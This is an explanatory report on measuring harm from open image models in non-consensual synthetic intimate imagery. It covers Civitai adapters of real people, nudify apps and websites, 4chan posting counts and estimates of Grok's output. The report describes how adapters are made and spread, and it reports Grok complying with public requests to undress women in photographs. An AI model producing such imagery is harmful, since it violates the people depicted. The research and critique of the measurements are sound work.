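# Measuring real-world harm from open image models in non-consensual intimate imagery

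## Synthetic intimate imagery and the open models that can make it

Synthetic intimate imagery is sexual or nude imagery, including video, that someone has made or altered with AI to show a real person without their consent. It is one form of image-based abuse, which covers making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images without consent, whether they are real or synthetic. Some of it comes from commercial websites and phone apps that "undress" an uploaded photograph, some from general-purpose chatbots, and some from open models, which are image and video generators that anyone can download and run at home. The policy argument about open models is over how much of the abuse would exist without them. Answering that question requires data, but the published figures are counts of quite different things, namely tools, images, victims, reports and arrests.

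### What the term covers

In the older form of image-based abuse, the abuser has to obtain a real intimate picture, such as a nude photograph that a partner sent in confidence or that a hacker stole. Making a synthetic image requires only an ordinary clothed photograph, so nearly everyone with a picture online is a possible victim.

People also use AI to make sexual images of cartoon characters and of people who do not exist. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), a study of two large internet forums, excludes these images but notes that fakes of fictional characters are common on Reddit. This exclusion is hard to apply on a hosting site, where a search can often separate sexual content from the rest but cannot separate real people from invented ones. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) therefore had to assume that a video model's popularity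 for sexual content in general is an informative proxy for its use against real people, which may well be right.

When the person shown is a child, the imagery is also child sexual abuse material, and different laws apply. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the U.S. federal law on intimate images, leaves material that is legally child pornography to other statutes, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, also points to separate provisions for the two categories. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline quoted by Kamachee and colleagues, says AI videos of child abuse "often" show real and recognisable victims, which implies that some do not, so a total for AI-made child abuse material is not a count of identifiable children.

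Researchers have not agreed on a name for non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) lists several labels, including AI-NCII, SNEACI, NSII and its own choice, SNCEI. It explains that "explicit" is narrower than "intimate", that "AI-generated" stresses the method, and that some writers keep "pornography" to stress the prurient purpose. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) adds that "deepfaked" on its own covers more than sexual abuse. This complicates the statistics, because a "deepfake model" in one paper may be any model of an identifiable person, clothed or not.

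Many people who work with victims avoid the term "deepfake pornography". McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, object that the man who coined "deepfake" was making these videos, that "fake" suggests the harm is unreal, and that "porn" normally means lawful material made by consenting adults. They prefer "sexual digital forgery". The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Guiding the Narrative* advises against using words that perpetrators invented, and the British online safety charity SWGfL prefers "synthetic" as more neutral and survivor-focused.

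### From face swaps to open video models

People faked nudes before AI, first with darkroom composites and later with Photoshop, but both took skill. In December 2017, Reddit users used a face-swap model to make nude pictures of women celebrities. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that their forum had more than 90,000 subscribers by the time Reddit banned it in February 2018. Many of them moved to MrDeepfakes, a dedicated site that closed in May 2025. Undressing apps had also appeared by 2019. One had over 95,000 active users and could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

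The early tools were awkward to use and their output was uneven. That changed in 2022 with the release of two models. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released in April, was closed, so people could use it only through the company's own service. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, released in August, was open. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 successfully at scale to make sexual images of particular people, while descendants of the first Stable Diffusion models became effective tools for doing so. The two models also differed in their training data. OpenAI had filtered out sexual images, while Stability AI had trained on a weakly curated scrape of the internet that contained a substantial amount of pornography and some child abuse material. The contrast therefore shows the combined effect of open release and unfiltered data, and cannot separate the two.

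A personalisation technique introduced in September 2022 made it possible to train an image generator to reproduce a specific person's likeness from a handful of photographs. Misuse had mainly targeted celebrities until then, but the technique made it possible to target private people using their social media pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that people published models of identifiable individuals at a faster rate after the German company Black Forest Labs released the open model Flux in August 2024.

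The pattern is the same for video. Among ten popular families of open video model, Kamachee and colleagues single out Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately popular for sexual content. But only Wan had a larger share of the sexual material than of the other material on all three of their measures. The results for the other three vary by the site searched.

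The most public episode involved a closed model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into it, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results in the replies. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain pictures of the target, generate the image in private and then publish it somewhere else. On X, a single public request replaced all four steps. Large-scale abuse therefore doesn't require open weights, because a company that filters its closed model loosely can also enable it.

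### Weights, variants and adapters

An image generator is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. During training, the developer adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it, until it can start from noise alone and produce a picture that fits a written description.

A closed model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, check images before returning them, keep records, and ban users who keep trying. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, filtered the output, required registration and suspended suspicious accounts. With an open model, users have the file and run it on a computer they control, so the developer never receives their requests and cannot refuse or log them. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion with a licence, a user agreement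 and a filter for sexual output, but Kamachee and colleagues judge that these were no substantial barrier. A company can hardly enforce terms against people it cannot see, and users control any filter that runs on their own machines. The developer also cannot recall copies that are already out, so its influence lies mostly in what it does before release, above all in its choice of training data.

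Owners of an open model can also train it further. In a harmless example from Hawkins and colleagues, someone who wants better pictures of livestock continues the training on photographs of cows, which produces a model variant. Changing every weight in a big model takes a lot of computing power, so most people use a shortcut called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose one layer of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, or a million numbers. LoRA leaves that grid frozen and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin grids of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000. Only the 16,000 numbers in the thin grids need training and storing. They make up the adapter, a small file that changes what the base model produces. Hawkins and colleagues report that training an adapter to depict a particular person can take around 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

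Adapters are small enough to share easily, and people publish them on model hosts such as Civitai and Hugging Face, where others download them, alter them and upload them again. An adapter works only on top of a base model. One download may lead to thousands of images or to none, so even a large number of adapters is poor evidence of how many images exist.

### The chain from training data to payment

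The model is one of several technologies that the abuse depends on. Ding and colleagues mapped these technologies using more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, news reports and state laws, and sorted them into 11 categories in five roles. The table uses their categories and adds the kind of measure that could act on each.

| Role | Technology | What it contributes | A measure that acts there |
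|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets | The pictures a model learns from | Filtering out sexual images before training |
| Creation | Generative AI models | The ability to produce the image | Safeguards in the weights |
| Creation | Generative AI interfaces | A simple way to use a model, including nudify services | Bans on nudify services; filters in chatbots |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Places to post or send the image | Removal on request |
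| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities | Advice, files and requests | Closing a forum |
| Proliferation and discovery | Search engines | Routes to tools and images | Lower ranking, warnings |
| Proliferation and discovery | Advertisement platforms | New customers for nudify services | Rejecting the advertisements |
| Proliferation and discovery | App stores | Easy installation | Removing apps |
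| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms | Storage for code, models and adapters | Rules against models of real people |
| Infrastructural support | Critical service providers | Hosting, domain names, sign-in | Ending service to a site |
| Monetization | Payment processors | Income for sellers | Refusing their payments |

A nudify service is a website, app or bot that uses an image model to turn an uploaded photograph into synthetic intimate imagery, usually for a fee. Kamachee and colleagues describe variants of open models powering such apps, but the services do not disclose which models they use, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced the connection. If most nudify services run on open models, any measure of the harm from open models should include the harm from this large commercial trade. It is plausible that most do, because open models are cheap and easy to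 alter, but there is still little direct measurement of how many do.

The map includes a technology only if several concrete sources documented its role, which guards against speculation but favours the parts of the chain that journalists can see. It also shows which technologies connect but not how much passes between them, so legislators cannot use it to decide which connection to target first.

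### Hard cases

Bikini edits are the most common hard case to classify. The U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, whose definition the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* borrows, defines nudity as uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple, and an edit that only puts a clothed woman into swimwear shows none of these. Fontana and colleagues still count such edits as synthetic intimate imagery. They confirmed that Grok had produced synthetic intimate imagery in 1,526 conversations from February and March 2026, and swimwear replacement accounted for 5.2% of them. The true share of swimwear edits is probably higher, because the much larger category of sexualised outfits (54.1%) also includes bikinis among its examples.

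Even with written instructions, people disagree about what counts as synthetic intimate imagery. Three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations for whether a user had requested such imagery. Their agreement was 0.725, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and one of the things they disagreed about was whether a picture was "intimate". It is sensible to count sexualising edits as synthetic intimate imagery, as the researchers do, and never to compare such a count with one that covers only nudity.

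The U.S. Congress limited the term "digital forgery" to images that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. A crude face swap may fall outside that definition and still humiliate the woman in it. Ding and colleagues note that the unconvincing images of the early years did serious harm.

Consent is even harder to observe. In 57 of those 1,526 conversations, users wrote as though they were the person in the picture, and in the other 1,469 they referred to someone else. Neither wording proves whether the person pictured consented, because a user may be lying or may have a friend's permission. Almost every count of this material relies on inferring the lack of consent from context.

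The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* punishes publishing synthetic intimate images and threatening to publish them, but not creating them privately. McGlynn and Toparlak argue that creation is itself a wrong, a new kind of voyeurism, and most jurisdictions already punish voyeurism whether or not the footage is shared. They reject the objection that a private picture is no worse than a private fantasy, because a picture leaves a file that can get out by malice, accident or hacking, and a victim who learns of it lives with that threat. This argument is strong for victims who find out. For those who never do, the case has to rest on the violation of their sexual autonomy, which not everyone will accept as a reason for criminal law. The definition used here includes unshared images in any case, but forum posts, takedown requests and hotline reports all miss them. A closed service could at least have a record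 of them, whereas an open model on a home computer need not leave any record outside the machine, so the counts are least complete where open models matter most.

When an adapter of a celebrity is published with only innocent sample pictures, researchers have to infer whether it is a tool for making synthetic intimate imagery. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images with the variants they studied, for ethical reasons, and instead looked for words such as "sexy" or "porn" in their names, tags and descriptions. This method can miss some adapters, because Civitai already prohibited sexual images of identifiable people, which gave uploaders a reason not to mention what an adapter was for. It can also wrongly include others, because some people want a film star's likeness for a parody or a poster. The place where an adapter is shared is better evidence of its purpose. Medeiros and colleagues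 found 156 adapters of 141 female celebrities in 4chan threads devoted to making this imagery, which leaves little doubt about what those adapters were for.

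## Availability: how many tools exist and how often they are downloaded

Availability means how many tools can make synthetic intimate imagery and how easily people can get them. It is the easiest part of the problem for an outsider to measure, because model hosts publish their catalogues and analytics firms estimate app downloads, whereas people mostly use the tools in private. Although the figures are large and precise, they can overstate or understate abuse. Download counts include people who may install a photo editor capable of creating fake nudes but use it only for ordinary edits such as cropping. Catalogues, meanwhile, omit adapters that their makers keep to themselves or share only in private groups.

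### Adapters of real people

Hawkins and colleagues made the most thorough count of downloadable tools, using only metadata (model names, tags, descriptions, dates and download totals). They checked that models tagged "Celebrity" by uploaders on Civitai were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, then collected every model with that tag from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Four in five were tagged as adapters.

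That works out at about 430 downloads per model, but the most popular models were downloaded far more often. The top hundred account for roughly 1.43 million downloads, nearly a tenth of the total. Of those hundred, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the women were actresses or musicians, and 14 of the hundred models depicted performers in pornography. Lower down the list, some of the people were celebrities only in a loose sense. More than a thousand models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

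A small group of enthusiasts supplied many of these models. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. About half of them had uploaded exactly one, but a single account had uploaded 975, so the number of models is a poor guide to the number of people making them.

Uploads reached almost 2,400 in December 2024. Civitai was only about two years old, so uploads would have grown whatever people were making, and a share is more informative than a count. To measure the share of models that depict real people, Hawkins and colleagues assembled a second dataset of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out little-used models (on Civitai, those with fewer than 250 lifetime downloads) and judged each remaining one by hand from its name and description. Real people were the subject of 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants.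 Nearly all the variants depicting real people were on Civitai; Hugging Face had fewer than 200.

The study's best-known figure, that 96% of the models depict women, comes from the roughly 2,080 real-person variants in this hand-labelled set, not from the 34,439. Extrapolating from that set is probably still fair. Only about a fifth of the "Celebrity" models had a tag for the subject's sex, but among those, "female" outnumbered "male" by 6,883 to 99.

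The share of Flux adapters on Civitai depicting real people rose steadily after August 2024 and reached 44.3% in December. Adapters uploaded in December had much less time to pass the 250-download threshold than those uploaded in August, so the December figure describes adapters that gained downloads quickly. Adapters of real people were also less popular than the rest. They made up 35% of the Flux variants examined on Civitai but 21% of the downloads, averaging about 670 downloads each against nearly 1,400 for the others. A count of adapters therefore overstates how much of the site's activity involved adapters of real people.

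These numbers are as of the end of 2024. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, so 34,439 isn't a reliable count for the site today.

### From likeness to sexual use

The metadata contains little direct evidence that people use these adapters to make sexual images. Of the 34,439 models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy", 0.2% had "nude" and 0.1% had "nsfw" (not safe for work). The scarcity of such tags weakens the case for reading the study as a count of 35,000 tools for synthetic intimate imagery.

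Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people discouraged frank labelling, which is a plausible explanation. The ban covered the images displayed on the site's pages and did not explicitly extend to the models, so uploaders could comply with its wording by choosing clothed sample pictures. One uploader nonetheless wrote that explicit training pictures had biased the model's output towards explicit images, and others asked users not to make sexual images but did nothing to prevent it. In the hand-labelled set, 257 of the real-person variants, about one in eight, also counted as openly sexual, usually because the person depicted works in pornography.

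The sex ratio in downloads is better evidence of sexual interest than the tags are. On Civitai, the hand-labelled variants depicting women had 1,455,532 downloads and those depicting men had 24,364, a ratio of about sixty to one. That is hard to explain without sexual interest. If people mainly wanted these adapters for parody, political jokes or film posters, men would be well represented, because many famous politicians, athletes and actors are men.

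Many users whose interest was sexual may still have wanted glamour shots rather than nudes, and only some definitions would count glamour shots as synthetic intimate imagery. Hawkins and colleagues also generated no images, so they could not report how many of the variants would produce a convincing nude when prompted. The share of these adapters that people used for synthetic intimate imagery is surely well above 0.2% and presumably below 100%, and metadata can't narrow that range much further.

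### Paid requests on Civitai

Requests are better evidence of intent than uploads, because the person asking has to write down what they want. Civitai has a feature called Bounties, in which a user offers virtual currency for a particular model or image and other users compete to supply it. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected all the bounties publicly listed when they ran their search, a total of 4,847 requests posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 62% asked for an adapter, a tool the requester could reuse, and 30% asked for finished images.

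Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of the requests as not safe for work, and by September 2024 such requests made up more than half of each week's total. The category includes more than sexual content, because they relied mainly on Civitai's own ratings of the sample pictures, and the mildest rating that qualified also covers graphic violence. For comparison, they ran the pictures through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged sexual content in 1,092 of the 4,704 requests that had a picture, or 23%. The tool checked only pictures and missed requests that were explicit only in their wording, so the sexual share of the market was probably between a quarter and a half.

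Requests for real people were much rarer, at 323, or 6.7% of the total. Women were the subject of 289 and men of 31, and actors and actresses were by far the largest group. Only 24 of the 323 requests were also classed as not safe for work.

The search that found 24 requests in more than a year probably missed others, so the low count does not show that Civitai's users had little interest in synthetic intimate imagery. The researchers used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to identify requests about real people. The model processed both text and images for requests with non-explicit pictures, but it would not process explicit images, so it classified those requests from the title and description alone. It would have missed a request that included a photograph of a woman next to an explicit sample if the text did not say she was real. The search also missed any requests that Civitai had already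 deleted, which are likely to have been among the worst.

The other 299 requests are a larger problem because a request for an adapter of an actress, illustrated with red-carpet photographs, counts as safe for work, and outsiders don't know what the requester later did with the adapter. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, which gave anyone with a sexual purpose another reason to hide it, but such requests continued to appear.

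Four requesters addressed consent. Three said they were the person depicted. After other users questioned the ethics of his request, the fourth said the pictures showed his wife. Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor the users deciding whether to accept the paid requests could verify these claims.

Making adapters of real people appears to be a hobby that earns little money. Requests classed as not safe for work paid $6.00 on average, compared with $5.30 for other requests, and the whole market totaled about $27,300 in the period. That total is a lower bound because some requesters discussed making additional payments outside the system. Hawkins and colleagues found that tips for uploads were also small, at roughly $1,500 for all the "Celebrity" models on Civitai.

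### Nudify websites

Customers of commercial nudify services don't need to find an adapter, own a suitable computer or learn any software. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular nudify websites that were easy to find. Most explicitly offered to undress women specifically. Their advertised features ranged from removing the clothes in the original photograph to placing the person in sexual positions, and they accepted payment through channels that included credit cards and cryptocurrency. A sample of 20 popular sites gives a good picture of what a typical customer would find, but it cannot show how many such sites exist.

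The most useful estimate of the trade's size comes from *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025), an investigation for the publication Indicator, which put the nudifier economy's revenue at up to $36 million a year as of July 2025. The services publish no accounts, so this is an outsider's estimate, and it is an upper bound. But even a tenth of that sum would be more than a hundred times the amount paid through Civitai's bounties. No stranger is going to make an adapter of someone's classmate or co-worker, so if the concern is photographs of such people, these services matter more than the model hosts' catalogues.

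### Apps with billions of downloads

The largest download figure in circulation is 5.5 billion. It comes from an October 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, which said it had found 135 nudify apps in the Apple and Google app stores. AppMagic, a firm that estimates app downloads and sales, supplied the download total and a revenue total of $3.9 billion.

Tech Transparency Project counted nudify apps in the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026. The counts appeared in *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (January), *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* (April), and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (October). Each time, testers searched the stores, installed the apps they found, and tried to undress a clothed woman in an AI-generated photograph or put her face on a naked body.

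| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | Terms such as "nudify" and "undress", plus a list of apps from CNBC | Seven, including "nudify", "deepnude" and "face swap" | Fourteen, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator" |
| Apps tested | Dozens of top results | First 10 for each term | First 15 for each term |
| Apps counted | 55 on Google Play and 47 on the App Store, or 64 different apps | 20 of 49 on Google Play and 18 of 46 on the App Store | 135 different apps |
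| Downloads to date | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Revenue to date | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

The group counted a different set of apps each time, and a much broader set in October. Its total for lifetime downloads fell by a third between January and April, which could not happen with a fixed set of apps, then rose more than elevenfold by October. The increase of about five billion therefore does not mean that people installed that many undressing apps over the summer.

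By October, both app stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so the 135 apps on that month's list came from the remaining search terms. Ordinary customers might type many of those terms when looking for a photo editor or a way to try on clothes. The average app on the October list had about 41 million downloads, a level typical of mass-market software, compared with 11 million in January.

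Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026), a news report on the investigation, lists conventional photo editors and AI image generators among the 135 apps and notes that the totals cover whole apps, not only their sexual features. The group also counted partial nudity, including edits that swap ordinary clothes for a bikini or lingerie. Apple objected to that, and its spokesperson said that some of the apps were conventional editing tools with legitimate and widely used features. Apple has an obvious interest in a narrow definition. The bikini edits belong in a count of synthetic intimate imagery, for the reasons that apply to Grok, but combining them with full nudity makes the apps look more alike than they are. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the group did not specify how many of the 135 could produce a fully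 nude image.

Another problem with lifetime totals is that they cover an app's whole life, while a test shows only what the app does on one day. Some developers add the undressing feature in an update after the store has approved the app, and every earlier download still counts towards the 5.5 billion. Apps can also lose the feature. In April, testers found that two apps from the January list would no longer produce nudity, though both would still put a woman in a bikini. The Polish developer of a dress-up app with over 10 million downloads told the group that it had never meant the app for undressing and had just released a fix for the Android version.

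The 5.5 billion figure counts installs of apps in which a tester later managed to undress or sexualise someone. It is a very loose upper limit on something nobody has measured. The figure of 135 is much sounder, and it is alarming as a measure of availability. The October testers used four accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy. The two ordinary accounts reached 61 of the apps on Apple's store and 47 on Google's. Parental controls cut the number on Apple's store to 24 but did not reduce it on Google's, where it was 51. The test did not measure how many teenagers install these apps.

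*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), an opinion article by a campaigner, wrongly describes the $3.9 billion as revenue that Apple and Google themselves made from nudify apps "such as Grok". The stores keep up to 30% of in-app purchases, so if customers paid $3.9 billion, the two companies received at most about $1.2 billion. Much of that came from people paying for ordinary editing features. The Tech Transparency Project had tested Grok in April, found that the app refused to undress women in uploaded photographs, and left it out of that month's count.

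Looking at how developers advertise is a better way to isolate the trade. *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), a November press release from Senator Ron Wyden, cites researchers who found that apps marketed in Meta's advertisements as generators of non-consensual sexual images had made over $100 million. Since the advertisements promised undressing, most of the paying customers probably came for it. This total is close to those from January and April, which came from more explicit searches than October's. It is a much more plausible measure than $3.9 billion of what people have spent in app stores to undress someone. However, it is cumulative, so it cannot simply be added to an annual estimate for websites.

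Narrow counts can also miss apps whose developers hide what they do. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that researchers found a network of over 400 apps and websites, traced to Chinese developers, in which the apps pose as harmless tools and reveal a deepfake interface only after installation. Hawkins and colleagues could classify adapters by reading their names and descriptions, but that method would not identify these apps. Someone has to install and try each one, and even the Tech Transparency Project's testers tried only the apps near the top of their search results.

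The app counts also don't isolate tools that use open models. The adapters on Civitai all belong to the open-model ecosystem, but an app may send its pictures to an open or a closed model. In April, testers found a chat app on Apple's store that produced a topless image on request. Its developer said that the images came from Grok, a closed model, and that they "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". The developer tightened the settings and kept using Grok.

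## Circulation: how much imagery is made and shared

Circulation is the amount of synthetic intimate imagery that people make or share in a particular place over a particular period. Some researchers count everything a site holds on one day, some count what users post over several weeks, and some calculate a share, such as the percentage of a chatbot's pictures that are synthetic intimate imagery. Converting a share into a count requires the total number of pictures, which the companies that know it rarely release.

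Nobody has a worldwide figure for how much of this imagery is made or shared, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one. No count includes the pictures that people make at home with open models and never share. Nudify services presumably know how many photographs they process, but they have little reason to tell anyone. Even public material can be hard to study. X rejected a data request that Fontana and colleagues made under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

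### What the dedicated sites held

MrDeepfakes was the largest open community for this material. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, crawled its public pages in October and November 2023. They recorded titles, uploaders and view counts but downloaded no videos, and they checked a tenth of their records by hand. The site held 42,986 videos from 1,880 accounts, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. The median video had 14,300 views, while the mean works out at about 35,000, so a minority of popular videos accounted for much of the viewing.

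These totals had built up since 2018. The uploads average only 20-odd a day over that time, but most of the growth came after 2021, so the daily rate in late 2023 was probably much higher. Public requests for custom videos more than tripled over the same period, and Han and colleagues found 830 threads offering to pay. Only 58 posts gave a price that a buyer or seller would accept, and the average was $87.50. The crawl missed private deals, non-English discussion and anything users had already deleted.

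Sites for still images can be much larger. French investigators counted roughly 300,000 images and 7,000 videos on one site, which had four million views a month before authorities took it down, according to the security company Malwarebytes (2026). The site had seven times as many still images as MrDeepfakes had videos, but the comparison doesn't mean much because a convincing face-swap video took skill and powerful hardware in 2023, while a single still takes far less work.

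### A 4chan board over 41 days

The most detailed count of new postings comes from 4chan, an image forum where most users are anonymous. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected archived threads from a board where people ask strangers to make sexual images. Its users posted 49,874 media files between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Cui and colleagues classed 24,105 of them as synthetic intimate imagery, or about 590 a day. Videos made up 34%, and most lasted five to eight seconds, roughly the default length for popular video generators.

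The files also included source photographs, memes and real pornography, so the researchers passed the images through a chain of detectors:

1. A nudity filter discarded pictures that were not sexually explicit.
2. Hive, a commercial detector, estimated whether each remaining picture came from an AI model. It labelled 13,539 as AI-generated, and all of these entered the count.
3. A detector that the researchers trained themselves examined the pictures that Hive had classed as real. It looked for photographs in which AI had altered only the clothed parts of the body, and it added 2,363.

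The evidence for the third detector is the weakest. The researchers trained and tested it on 103 pairs of images, each an original photograph and an undressed version, and it made no errors on the 42 images they held back for testing. If 21 of those were originals, a detector that wrongly flags one real photograph in ten would still have about an 11% chance of classifying all 21 correctly.

The choice of training pictures is a bigger problem. The originals presumably showed clothed people, since requests for undressing usually come with an ordinary photograph. A detector can separate such pairs by detecting nudity, without learning to recognize AI editing. In the actual chain, however, a filter had already classified every picture as nude before it reached the detector, which therefore had to tell edited nudes from genuine ones. The test doesn't show that it can. This has little effect on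 the total, which would still be 21,742 without those 2,363 pictures.

More than half of the total depends on Hive. Cui and colleagues chose it because it had performed best at distinguishing human art from AI-generated images in an earlier comparison, but they report no accuracy check on the forum's own pictures. For videos, they checked a random sample of 200, found that more than 98% were AI-made sexual content, and counted all 8,203. This is reasonable because even if the sample was unlucky, only a few hundred videos would be wrongly counted.

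None of these steps tests whether the person in the picture exists. The board is devoted to requests about particular people, so most of the images probably show real people, but some images of invented women must have been counted. The nudity filter probably removed many bikini and lingerie edits, which other researchers would include. The figure of 24,105 is therefore a good estimate of the explicit AI imagery on one board, most of which probably depicts real people.

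Sixty-one named accounts with at least five items each posted 4,981 items, a fifth of the total, and the busiest posted 780. Posting could be more concentrated than this, because about 91% of posts on the board were anonymous and a prolific maker can post both under a name and anonymously. If two or three such people lose interest, the daily count can drop noticeably without any change in the law or the technology.

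### Counting from text alone

Medeiros and colleagues studied a long-running series of threads about making this imagery on a different 4chan board. They collected 282,154 comments over the 165 days from 9 June to 21 November 2025 but, for ethical reasons, did not view or store any pictures. They could tell from the page code that 119,418 comments had an image or video attached, about 720 a day. Some of those attachments were surely jokes or source photographs, so the count is an upper limit on the number of comments with synthetic intimate imagery directly attached. It excludes files shared through links.

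To find out what people were doing in the comments, the researchers labelled 400 by hand and used them to train a text classifier. It marked 111,470 comments as sharing content. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if both precision (the share of positive labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) are high. A perfect score is 1. On 200 new comments, the average F1 was 0.68 for actions such as sharing or requesting, and 0.92 for mentions of resources such as adapters, which the researchers found with simple keyword searches. The difference makes sense because a search can find a tool's name, but a comment such as "here you go" has to be read in context.

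Medeiros and colleagues found that most of the classifier's errors were missed labels, so they regard their counts as lower bounds. That is fair for the number of comments in which someone shared something. But the finding does not make 111,470 a lower bound on the number of synthetic intimate images, because nobody checked what the pictures showed.

The two 4chan studies differ most on how often people got what they asked for. Cui and colleagues identified 16,876 requests and matched 22.6% of them to a result. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for images, or 0.4%, received one. The boards have different habits, and regulars on the one Medeiros and colleagues studied seem to prefer teaching newcomers to make their own images. But much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Medeiros and colleagues counted a request as filled only if their text-based labels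 could identify a reply to it as a delivery. Cui and colleagues used face recognition to search the whole thread for the same person, which would catch a picture posted without replying to anyone. It could also credit a request with a picture of the same actress made for another user. The true rates are probably closer together than the reported ones.

Medeiros and colleagues also collected 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI content. They used these to study advertising and did not count images. Commercial nudify services came up in 3,683 of the posts and comments (4.7%), and two thirds of those mentions included a referral link that could earn the poster credits. The keyword search had one false match in 400, but it would have missed any service not on the researchers' list of 54.

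### Grok: from 5.3% to about 3%

Researchers who study forums see only what people choose to post, so they can't tell what share of a generator's output is abusive. Grok's public account on X is an exception, because the request, the source photograph and the result often appear in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to check Grok's replies page at random times between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Each check returned about twenty of the latest conversations. They made up to 3,000 checks a day, which gathered roughly 60,000 conversations.

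They then ran Qwen3.5, an open model that processes text and images, on the conversations in which Grok had produced a picture. The model classified each one by whether the user had explicitly asked for synthetic intimate imagery and whether Grok had complied. A human annotator reviewed every conversation flagged for both.

| Stage | Conversations | Share of those analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers collected the conversation | 2,039,067 | |
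| Grok had produced an image | 51,477 | |
| The image was still online | 50,041 | 100% |
| The model flagged it | 2,643 | 5.28% |
| The annotator confirmed it | 1,526 | 3.05% |
| The requester did not claim to be the person shown | 1,469 | 2.94% |

The annotator rejected 1,117 of the 2,643 flags, or 42%. The model had wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of the conversations that contained no such imagery, but those conversations outnumbered the real cases by about 32 to one, so even a low error rate produced many false flags. Any detector will have this problem where the imagery is rare. On the 4chan request board, where about half of all files qualified, the same error rate would have made false flags a much smaller share of the total.

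A simple formula corrects for both kinds of error:

true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

The annotator reviewed 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, a precision of 0.577. Multiplying 5.28% by this precision gives the published 3.05%. Recall is harder to establish because the annotator did not review unflagged conversations, which would contain any cases the model missed.

Fontana and colleagues estimated the model's recall on the 200 conversations that three of them had labelled, treating the majority label as correct. The model had flagged half of these conversations. Its recall was 0.985 for requests and 0.983 for Grok's compliance. The researchers conclude that they probably missed few cases.

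This conclusion is too optimistic, because half of the conversations in the test sample were flagged, compared with only one in nineteen in the full data. In the test sample, a recall of 0.98 means about one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. The same rate across the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full data would mean about 474 missed cases. If the one miss was a genuine case of synthetic intimate imagery, the best estimate of the total is therefore about 2,000 conversations, or 4.0%, and the model's recall was nearer to 0.76. Because this estimate rests on a single miss, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about a dozen missed conversations to about 2,600, which would put the true share between 3.1% and 8.2%. Labelling another thousand unflagged conversations would narrow this range considerably.

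The two ends of the published range, 2.94% and 3.05%, differ only in whether they include the 57 requests from users who claimed to be the person shown, so the range is not a margin of error.

Missing images are another reason to treat 3% as a low estimate. The researchers could not retrieve the images for 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, and abusive images are more likely than others to disappear. If all 1,436 had been abusive, the share would have been 5.8%, but that is very unlikely. The estimate could also be too high, since one person made all the final decisions. If a second annotator had reversed a tenth of the 2,643 decisions in the same direction, the share would have changed by about half a percentage point.

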